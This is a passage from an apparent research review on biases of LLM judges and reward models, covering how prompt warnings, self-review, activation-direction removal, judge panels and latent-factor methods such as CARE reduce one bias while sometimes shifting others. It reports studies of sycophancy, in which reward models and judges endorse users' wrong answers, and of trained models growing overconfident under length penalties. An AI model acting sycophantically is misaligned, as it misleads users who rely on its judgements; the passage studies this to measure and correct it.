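A correction can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's without making the judge less biased. Claude got its best MT-Bench result with the combined method, but its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone cut Claude's style bias to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The combined method lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's only to 0.74, and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35.

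These scores come from 50 pairs shown in both orders, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 to 0.19. The rise to 0.73 could easily be chance. Even the fall to 0.49 is uncertain, though the fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro makes it more believable. Surprisingly, the benefit of reasoning almost disappeared when the prompt also included a rubric, and the study doesn't explain why.

The results for padding are less encouraging. A positive score in this table means that the judge preferred the longer answer:

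| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With the combined method, four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer, and the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.33. GPT-4o had no visible preference for length with the plain prompt but a clear one with either correction. Soumik found no method that reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

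Most of these changes are small for a test with 50 pairs, and all five judges saw the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A real effect is still plausible, because a judge that has to write an analysis or give points for completeness must find something to say about each answer, and a longer answer offers more material. Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

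Changes in how often the judge declares a tie also make these scores harder to interpret. The correct verdict on all these pairs is a tie, so a prompt that makes the judge more decisive can raise all its bias scores even if its preferences stay the same. This can't fully explain Claude's scores, because its preference changed direction. If reasoning made Claude as decisive on the style pairs as it did on MT-Bench, the fall in its style bias is more impressive.

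In an earlier version of the paper, averages across four judges suggested that the swap reduced style bias by 0.12 and increased verbosity bias by 0.07, and that the rubric reduced verbosity bias by 0.11. Soumik then corrected the test for the order of the answers. In the revised results, the swap changes style scores by at most 0.06 and verbosity scores by at most 0.16. Soumik describes the side effects as smaller and less consistent in direction than the original analysis suggested.

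The uncorrected test would have produced side effects like this by itself. If the markdown answer always comes first, a judge's preference for the first position counts as style bias. Swapping the answers removes that preference from the style score, so the swap would appear to reduce style bias when it had only removed position bias.

### Warnings and second opinions

A user can also tell the judge which bias to avoid, or have a model check the verdict for it. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, using about 500 pairs for each of seven biases. One method added a warning about the bias to the prompt. In another, the judge reviewed its own verdict for the bias and then judged again. In a third, the review was written by RBD-8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four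 of the seven biases.

Self-review improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings worked best against fake citations, raising Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. But warnings about formatting lowered accuracy for all three judges, and warnings about length lowered it for two. These drops were at most one percentage point and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that those warnings helped.

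The outside critic had clearer mixed effects:

| Judge | Accuracy on verbosity test | Same verdict in both orders | Accuracy on formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% → 97.8% | 87.4% → 82.0% | 97.6% → 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% → 97.2% | 80.0% → 76.2% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% → 89.4% | 83.7% → 60.4% | 91.2% → 88.6% |

With the critic's help, every judge did better on the verbosity test but became less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. RBD-8B's training included position bias, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the loss of consistency. Perhaps the critic reviews each order separately. If it objects to the verdict in only one order, the judge may revise one of two verdicts that previously agreed. All three judges also did worse on the test for formatting bias, which the critic's training did not include.

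This is the closest thing to a direct trade-off between two biases in recent judges, and Gemma's loss of consistency is far too large to be chance. However, the verbosity and position tests used different questions, so they don't show that the verdicts the critic corrected for length were the ones that became sensitive to order.

A judge that reviews its own verdict might introduce a new bias by favoring that verdict. Yin and colleagues checked this by telling Claude either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from a different model. The results differed by no more than 0.8 percentage points for any of the seven biases, so self-preference doesn't seem to affect the review.

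Mentioning several biases at once also did little harm. When the reviewing instructions defined all seven without saying which one was relevant, Claude still improved on five of the tests. Its score fell from 95.4% to 94.4% on the test where the prompt reports a majority opinion, and by 0.2 points on the formatting test. Neither drop is large enough to mean much.

These tests cannot detect overcorrection. In the tests for citations, confident wording and formatting, the researchers always added the feature to the wrong answer and left the right answer plain. A judge that had learned to distrust formatting and always chose the plain answer would score 100%. Yin and colleagues argue that self-review did not overcorrect on the citation test because it never turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. But the answer with citations was always wrong on that test, so overcorrecting against citations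 could not have produced an incorrect verdict.

A fair test would also include pairs in which the well-formatted answer is right. Overcorrection is a realistic worry, since Christian and Mazor found that telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned its strong lean towards the user into a lean against the user. Overcorrection can also stop one bias from offsetting another. For example, if a user relies on formatting to offset a judge's dislike of long answers, an instruction that reverses the judge's preference for formatting makes both biases count against a long, well-formatted answer.

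### Evidence from other kinds of bias

Researchers on social stereotypes have studied these side effects, which they often call bias spillover, more directly. They correct a model's bias in one category and then test it on others. Stereotyping is a different subject from choosing between answers, but these studies give some idea of how well researchers can change one tendency in a language model without affecting others.

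*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing techniques on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one category of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured the effect on all four. Scores for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests.

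Those percentages count opposite outcomes, so they don't show that the corrections did more harm elsewhere than on their targets. The score also mixes bias with general competence. It is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50,

where LMS is how often the model prefers a sensible continuation of a text to an irrelevant one, and SS is how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite (both in percent, with 50 the ideal for SS). A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If a correction damages the model so that its LMS falls to 80, the score drops to 64, although the model is no more biased than before.

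General damage probably accounts for much of the result. Targeting profession lowered the average score for profession itself by 3.16 points. Targeting race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20. Chand and colleagues also found many cases where the stereotype score fell for the target and rose for another category. These are closer to real spillover, but a technique that changed the scores at random would produce some of them too.

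Of the four techniques, an instruction to avoid the stereotype is the most similar to a judge prompt. It lowered the targeted stereotype score in 45% of runs, which is no better than chance. The models were small and some were not trained to follow instructions, so a modern judge would probably respond better.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found little harmful spillover at first sight. They used multiple-choice questions about short scenes to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias. They then tested the models on questions about other characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models.

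The researchers then separated the questions by whether the scene contained enough information to answer them. Accuracy on the answerable questions again rose for every characteristic. On the ambiguous ones, where the right answer was some form of "unknown", accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Llama 3.1 8B also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions still rose by about 3 points, so the average alone would have hidden these losses.

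An answer of "unknown" resembles a judge's tie. A correction that makes a model more likely to give a definite answer will help when there is one and hurt when there isn't. Reasoning and swaps had opposite effects of this kind on the judges. This could explain some of the losses on physical appearance, but not why most other characteristics didn't show them. The training and the tests also used the same style of question, and Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the format.

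The best-known result of this kind comes from computer vision. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, meaning cues such as the background that often accompany an object but don't define it. They built a set of car images, UrbanCars, in which they controlled several misleading cues, and found that existing methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. They also propose a method that they say reduces reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

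*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, listed the influence of shortcuts on one another as a subject for future research, so the question was still open for language models at that time. Correcting a judge through its prompt may not have the same effect as correcting an image classifier through training. A classifier that can no longer use the background during training still has to predict the labels, so it can reduce its errors by relying more on another cue that happens to fit them. A new prompt doesn't change a judge's weights or give it labels to fit. Retraining a judge or a reward model is more like training the classifier if long answers, tidy formatting and agreement with the user all tend to go with the preferred response in the preference data.

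## Removing biases inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights can try to remove a bias from the model's internal calculations instead of editing the prompt. While a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in that space. For example, the activations for long answers may lie further along one direction than those for short answers. If a bias depends on such a direction, removing the direction might remove the bias without changing the rest of the judgement.

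### Finding and subtracting a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on reward models. To find a direction for length, they took pairs of correct solutions to the same maths problem, one long and one short. For each solution they recorded h, the activations for the last token just before the model turns them into a reward. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

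p = (mean h of the long solutions − mean h of the short solutions), rescaled to length 1.

The dot product p·h then measures how far any new answer lies along the direction. Subtracting that component gives

h_new = h − (p·h) p,

and p·h_new is 0 for every answer.

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, r = w·h + constant, the subtraction changes each reward by −(w·p)(p·h). The factor w·p is how much the reward changes for each unit step along the direction. The subtraction removes either a bonus or a deduction for length, so nobody has to know in advance which way the bias goes.

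The direction p includes every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the long solutions also had more headings, p would be partly a formatting direction. Confounding can therefore affect a correction to activations as well as tests of verdicts.

### When two directions overlap

Removing one direction leaves another unchanged only if the two are at right angles. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p₁ is a length direction and p₂ is a formatting direction, with p₁·p₂ = 0.6 because long answers in the examples tended to be formatted. Suppose also that one answer measures 2 for length and 1 for formatting.

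| Correction | Length, p₁·h | Formatting, p₂·h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Subtract the length component | 0 | −0.2 |
| Subtract both components as first measured | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Make the directions orthogonal, then subtract | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting length also removes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from formatting, so a formatted answer now looks slightly less formatted than a neutral one. Subtracting both components as first measured is worse because it removes the shared part twice.

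The solution is to keep p₁ and strip its component out of p₂:

q₁ = p₁, and q₂ = p₂ − (p₁·p₂) p₁, rescaled to length 1.

This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. For any number of directions treated this way, the correction is

h_new = h − α Σ (q_k·h) q_k.

Here α is the strength of the correction, which Fein and colleagues set to 1 in all but one experiment. When α = 1, every original direction measures 0 after the correction, whichever came first in the procedure.

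Making the bias directions orthogonal avoids subtracting their overlap twice, but removing them still removes part of anything else that overlaps with them. If thoroughness lies partly along the length direction, removing that direction makes the model less able to reward thorough answers.

### Length, and models that overcorrect for it

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a public ranking, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder. For each maths problem, the reward model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one that was either short (171 words) or long (477 words). A model that ignores length should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

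| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the texts were similar in length, and its 83.7% score came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models were biased toward shorter texts. AllenAI's model was 25 percentage points less likely to pick the correct answer when that answer was long, so it often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

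The developers of these models had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias against length. This is plausible, although they had no earlier version of the same models for comparison.

Another possible explanation is that the long answers were worse, since a small language model wrote them by expanding the short ones and could have added mistakes. In that case, the direction would represent mistakes as well as length, and removing it should have lowered accuracy on the short answers. That accuracy changed by less than one point for the four newer models. The correction closed most of the gap for three of these models, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant.

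The researchers then applied the maths-based direction to RewardBench2, a varied test of whether a reward model scores the preferred response highest. DeBERTa's rewards had a correlation of 0.611 with response length before the correction and 0.067 after it. This is a large effect on unfamiliar material, but even before the correction DeBERTa barely distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones, with average rewards of 0.514 and 0.509 respectively.

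The newer models' results are harder to interpret. Their rewards rose with length on RewardBench2, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, even though they penalised length on the maths problems. Removing the direction raised the correlations further, from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI's model. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing an overcorrection, but it could also be a new length bias. The correlations don't show which, because they don't control for quality and longer responses may be better on this test.

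A correction that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. In 2025 Huang and colleagues published a method that estimates how reward changes with length over a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Fein and colleagues looked at 64 answers to the same prompt, all four newer models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after this correction. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the average correlation within a prompt went from +0.09 to −0.23. The within-prompt correlation matters more because judges and reward models choose between answers to the same question.

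Removing a length direction did better here, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers for this test instead of reusing the one from maths. They also had each model pick the best of 64 answers to maths questions. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because DeBERTa's rose by 3.6 points. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

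### Removing several directions at once

Fein and colleagues also found directions for position and for expressions of uncertainty. Because this kind of reward model reads one answer at a time, position here means the place of the chosen option in a list within the question. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first over the last. Removing the position directions worked unevenly across models. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

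The uncertainty bias was more consistent. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the penalty was within four points of zero for every model.

When the researchers removed several directions together, mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They don't count this as a meaningful loss because it is within a 5-point margin. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the five best models in the ranking, but the largest loss was only 1.9 points, for AllenAI's model. Removing the length direction alone lowered its accuracy by the same amount.

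This is good evidence that joint removal leaves most of a reward model's ability intact. But Fein and colleagues did not report how much length, position or uncertainty bias remained afterwards. Because the directions are orthogonal, each one must measure zero after removal, but some of the bias can remain, as the uneven results for position show.

Removing the biases jointly also reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 10.7 to 5.5, while its accuracy stayed at 85.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a smaller gap means a less confident preference. If two responses' rewards differed by 2 and the gap shrank in the same proportion, the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is better would drop from 88% to 74%, although the ranking would be the same.

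### Why sycophancy resists the same treatment

Like Feng and colleagues, Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by having a user suggest an answer, but they used correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. They counted a reward model as agreeing with a suggestion if it gave that answer the highest reward. They kept only questions that the model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
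|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa's figures are hard to interpret as sycophancy because a weak model gets some questions right by luck, and the filter keeps those too. Luck is a less convincing explanation for AllenAI's model, which is much more accurate but still endorsed the user's wrong answer in 58% of cases.

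Removing a direction built from examples of agreeing and disagreeing with the user reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks. But on questions the model could not answer alone, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths, the removal made AllenAI's model agree with wrong suggestions more often (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and accept useful ones much less often (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

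An ideal correction would remove the user's influence when the model knows the answer and keep it when the model doesn't. Subtracting a single direction treats both cases alike. The two cases are also hard to tell apart from the activations. When the researchers trained a classifier to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 for the five models. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) A classifier separating long answers from short ones had an AUC of 0.84 for DeBERTa and above 0.99 for the newer models.

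### A weak preference for some models' style

The study also tested whether reward models prefer particular language models' writing. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable a response was to that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this measure with the rewards for 4,800 responses. The average size of the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 across the five reward models, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. The highest individual correlation was 0.37, or about 14% of the variation, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

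This doesn't look much like self-preference. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B even slightly penalised text typical of its own base model. Text quality could also explain part of the pattern, since the analysis does not control for it and text typical of a stronger model may be better.

Fein and colleagues class style sensitivity with sycophancy, as a bias too complex for a simple linear correction. Their evidence is weaker for style sensitivity than for sycophancy. A classifier detected the style difference in the activations with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to about 0.53, near the chance level of 0.5, in four of the five models. Position bias, which they class as simple, showed a similar pattern in two models. A direct test would remove the style direction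 and measure the correlations again.

### Overlapping directions in LLM judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias directions in prompted judges that score one answer from 1 to 10. They altered each of 4,500 answers from nine benchmarks with seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. The table shows how much each cue changed the average score from Llama-3.1-8B, which was 5.84 for the unaltered answers.

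| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed source (GPT-4 or GPT-2) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Length (slightly longer or shorter) | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Previous reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations (added, or marked as missing) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone (scholarly or emotional) | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Claimed revision (refined or unreviewed) | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Author's stated social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |

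In all seven judges in the study, unfavourable cues generally had larger effects than favourable ones. Even a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered Llama's score. The effect of one version of a cue is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the opposite version, which matters to anyone who hopes to offset one cue with another.

The researchers then examined the activations of three open-weight judges. To find the directions they used later, they selected answers whose score had changed by at least two points and summarised how the activations differed between the original and altered versions. Adding a direction to the activations at one layer lowered the scores of unaltered answers, much as the cue itself did. Subtracting it from altered answers returned their scores close to the original. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. These results are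 strong evidence that the directions influence scores, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that the judge normally relies on them alone.

To test whether the directions were specific to each bias, they replaced one bias's direction with another's, at the same layer and strength. The wrong direction changed scores less than half as much as the right one, but about three to four times as much as a random direction. So the directions partly overlap, and subtracting one would probably affect the others.

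Some of this overlap may be unrelated to bias, because choosing answers by how far their scores fell could give every direction a component that represents a low score. The directions are also imprecise. Two families of methods for estimating the same bias gave directions with cosines of only 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 would mean identical. Xu and colleagues estimate that each bias occupies three to five dimensions, so a single direction only approximates it.

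Each altered answer carried only one cue. The study therefore doesn't show whether the directions for length and for a famous model's name would add together when an answer has both cues, or whether subtracting both directions would restore a fair score. None of the cues involved position, markdown or the user's opinion.

The activations may still be useful for judging individual verdicts. A simple classifier using the bias directions predicted which altered answers would lose at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it was not trained on. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63.

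### Does correcting one bias redirect it?

Fein and colleagues suggest that correcting a single feature may redirect a bias instead of removing it, because misleading features correlate with quality and with one another. They did not test this. They checked how each correction affected its own target and overall accuracy, but not, for example, whether removing length bias made a reward model more sycophantic. They cite *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same two lead authors, for the suggestion.

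That paper does contain a test, with a different kind of correction. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to earn high rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. They deducted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated the training four times at each setting. These are the results at the two extremes:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
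|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

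The penalty clearly had side effects, but calling them a redirected bias is an interpretation. Hedges take up words, so a model penalised for length might drop them even if the reward model did not favour confident answers. It might also drop reasoning that it needed to answer correctly. A control could apply the same length penalty with a reward model that lacks the uncertainty bias. If confidence still rose, brevity alone would explain it.

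The mechanism itself is sound, and a simple case shows how it works. Training of this kind raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. Suppose the reward contains g_len × length + g_conf × confidence, and both features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers. At the optimum, average confidence has shifted by

[g_conf × var(confidence) + g_len × cov(length, confidence)] / β,

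where β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Let g_len be 0.8, g_conf 0.4, both variances 1, the covariance −0.5 (longer answers hedge more) and β 1. The shift is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so training seems to have no effect on confidence. If a correction sets g_len to 0, the shift becomes 0.4. The preference for confidence was there all along, and the preference for length had masked it.

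The covariance in this formula comes from the model being trained, so no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and scores on a fixed test, and differ only in the starting model. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds but also shifts another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth.

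They also found a relationship of this kind between length and sycophancy. Eight language models replied to posts about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Among 14,375 replies, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattering replies, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

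The question remains open for the removal of directions. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the length direction from the earlier paper by having reward models choose the best of many answers. Quality improved for four of the five models. The exception in Fein and colleagues' results is AllenAI's model, whose choices won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those of the uncorrected version. Neither paper measured the confidence or sycophancy of the chosen answers, so this loss could come from overcorrecting length or from shifting the choice towards another bias. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none that measured whether the corrected models became more confident.

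## Correcting several biases together

Correcting one bias can leave another with nothing to offset it, so researchers have also looked for ways to reduce several at once. One way is to remove several internal directions from the judge, but this requires access to its weights and a direction for each bias. The alternatives are to combine several judges, to estimate what the judges' errors have in common, or to train a judge on examples of many biases.

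### Panels of judges

A panel gives the same item to several judges and averages their scores or takes a majority vote. The method doesn't require knowing which biases the judges have, but it works only to the extent that their errors differ.

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 but is padded, and three judges each add 0.8 points for the padding. The judges also make separate errors of +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, so their scores are 7.4, 6.3 and 6.7, which average 6.8. The separate errors cancel, but the 0.8 remains, and adding a hundred more judges with the same bias would not remove it.

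In practice, errors are often partly shared. If each judge's error varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average over n judges has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 0.87σ |
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.82σ |
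| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.77σ |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71σ |

With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited panel is no better than two independent judges.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured the benefit with ten fairly recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Combining each model with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales gave 120 judge designs for each task. "Bias" in this study is the average difference between a design's ratings and people's, after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. It shows whether a judge rates too high or too low overall, but does not measure the effects of length or position.

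The researchers then formed panels of three judges. When the judges were different models and could also differ in prompt and scale, the average size of the bias fell by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. These were reductions in already small biases, from about 0.07 to 0.04 points for sentiment and from 0.16 to 0.10 for toxicity. When the three models shared a prompt and a scale, the reductions were only 27.9% and 18.6%.

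If the biases were independent and normally distributed around zero, a panel of three would reduce their average size by about 42%. The mixed panels came fairly close to this, but the panels whose judges shared a prompt and scale fell well short, which suggests that judges with the same design tend to make the same errors. For example, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, and a panel whose members all use that scale will tend to keep the error.

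Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the size of the panel from two judges to five. Going from one judge to two gave the largest improvement in every case, and adding judges beyond three gave little more. The table shows that gains also shrink when errors are independent, so this levelling off isn't evidence of shared errors.

The study's other task shows how hard shared errors can be to detect. The same models marked answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer for comparison. Whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, which settled 553 of the 600 items. Any mistake that at least 90% of the designs made therefore counted as correct in the judges' average accuracy of 96.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that using the judges' own consensus weakens their findings on accuracy.

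Judges accepted a wrong answer in 68% of the recorded mistakes, and in 97% of those made by Gemini 3.7 Flash. A majority vote among lenient judges is likely to be lenient too.

### Judges that read one another's verdicts

The members of an ordinary panel work separately. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two arrangements in which one model sees what another has written. In a debate, a judge scores two answers and explains its scores, a critic responds with its own assessment, and the judge revises its verdict or keeps it. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree. In the other arrangement, several models judge separately, and a "meta-judge" reads their judgements and either selects one or writes its own verdict.

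The researchers changed one thing at a time and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers, lengthened the second answer, told the judge that most people preferred one answer, or asked it to reason about the question first. They call sensitivity to the last two changes bandwagon bias and chain-of-thought bias. The table gives the share of unchanged verdicts on MT-Bench for one judge, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, after three rounds of debate with different critics:

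| Critic | Position | Verbosity | Bandwagon | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| The same model | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 65.8% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7% | 64.4% | 67.5% | 64.6% |

With every critic, all four figures fell after the first round, and later rounds changed them little. Only the bandwagon figure with the Llama critic recovered to its starting level. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies all four biases.

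The results may also reflect a judge that is less stable in general. A critic that tends to disagree gives the judge more opportunities to change its verdict for any reason, and random changes would lower consistency in every column. The chain-of-thought column makes this explanation more plausible, because consistency fell there about as much as elsewhere even though asking for reasoning first does not favour either answer. Repeating identical debates would show how much of the fall is random.

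Meta-judges did better. A meta-judge that selected an existing judgement was about as biased as a single judge, but one that wrote its own verdict after reading the others was less biased. Adding a model modified to have no position bias helped in debates but made little difference to meta-judges.

In all these tests, every model in the system saw the altered prompt. If the judge and the critic both favor padded answers, their discussion gives neither a reason to discount the padding. Because each test changed only one thing, the results also can't show how debate affects a verdict when the longer answer comes first and is said to be popular.

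### Estimating what the judges share

A panel would work better if someone could estimate the shared error and subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this using a table of the judges' scores, with a row for each answer and a column for each judge. (This Zhao did not write the code study.) CARE assumes that the scores depend on each answer's quality, Q, and on one or more confounders, C, that influence several judges. Q and C are latent (not directly observed), and the user does not have to say what the confounders are.

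A simplified version of the idea is

J_i = a_i Q + c_i C + noise,

where J_i is the score from judge i, and a_i and c_i are that judge's sensitivities to quality and to the confounder. Suppose C is length and three judges are equally sensitive to quality, with a = 1, but have length sensitivities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The plain average of their scores is Q + 0.5C. A weighted sum with weights of −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6 removes C and keeps Q at full strength.

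This works only because the judges differ in their sensitivity to length. If all three had a length sensitivity of 1, each score would be Q + C, and any weighted sum that gave Q a coefficient of 1 would give C a coefficient of 1 too. No method could separate Q from C using these scores alone.

CARE has to estimate the sensitivities without seeing Q or C. For numerical scores it does so in four steps:

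1. It calculates how the judges' scores vary together and inverts the resulting covariance matrix. For normally distributed scores, an entry of zero in the inverse means that two judges are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
2. It splits this inverse into S − L. S contains a few direct links between pairs of judges, and L contains the broad pattern created by a small number of latent variables.
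3. It finds the main directions in L, each of which is a list of weights with one weight per judge. It treats the strongest direction as quality and the others as confounders.
4. It uses the quality direction to weight the judges' scores, which gives an estimate of Q for each answer. When the directions overlap, it can also subtract the confounders' weights.

This version is called CARE-SVD. A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits cases where quality is a category, such as correct or incorrect. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once Q and C are known, and examines how the scores of all three groups vary together. This can identify latent variables that remain ambiguous when judges are compared only in pairs.

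### What CARE has to assume

CARE-SVD needs strong assumptions, because many different mixtures of quality and length would explain the same L equally well. The proof that it can recover the right directions assumes that the latent variables are independent and differ in strength. It also assumes that quality and the confounders influence the judges in different patterns, formalized as orthogonal directions.

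Both requirements are doubtful for the biases in this report. Better answers are often longer, so quality and length may not be independent. And if every judge responds positively to quality, a length direction can be orthogonal to the quality direction only if some judges reward length and others penalise it. The proof allows small departures from orthogonality, but the departure is large if all the judges favour length equally.

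The method also assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence. Zhao and colleagues checked this on six scoring datasets, where the strongest direction always gave the smallest error. But in a simulation where a confounder influenced most of the judges' measurements, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of judges and used a few labelled examples to identify the quality variable.

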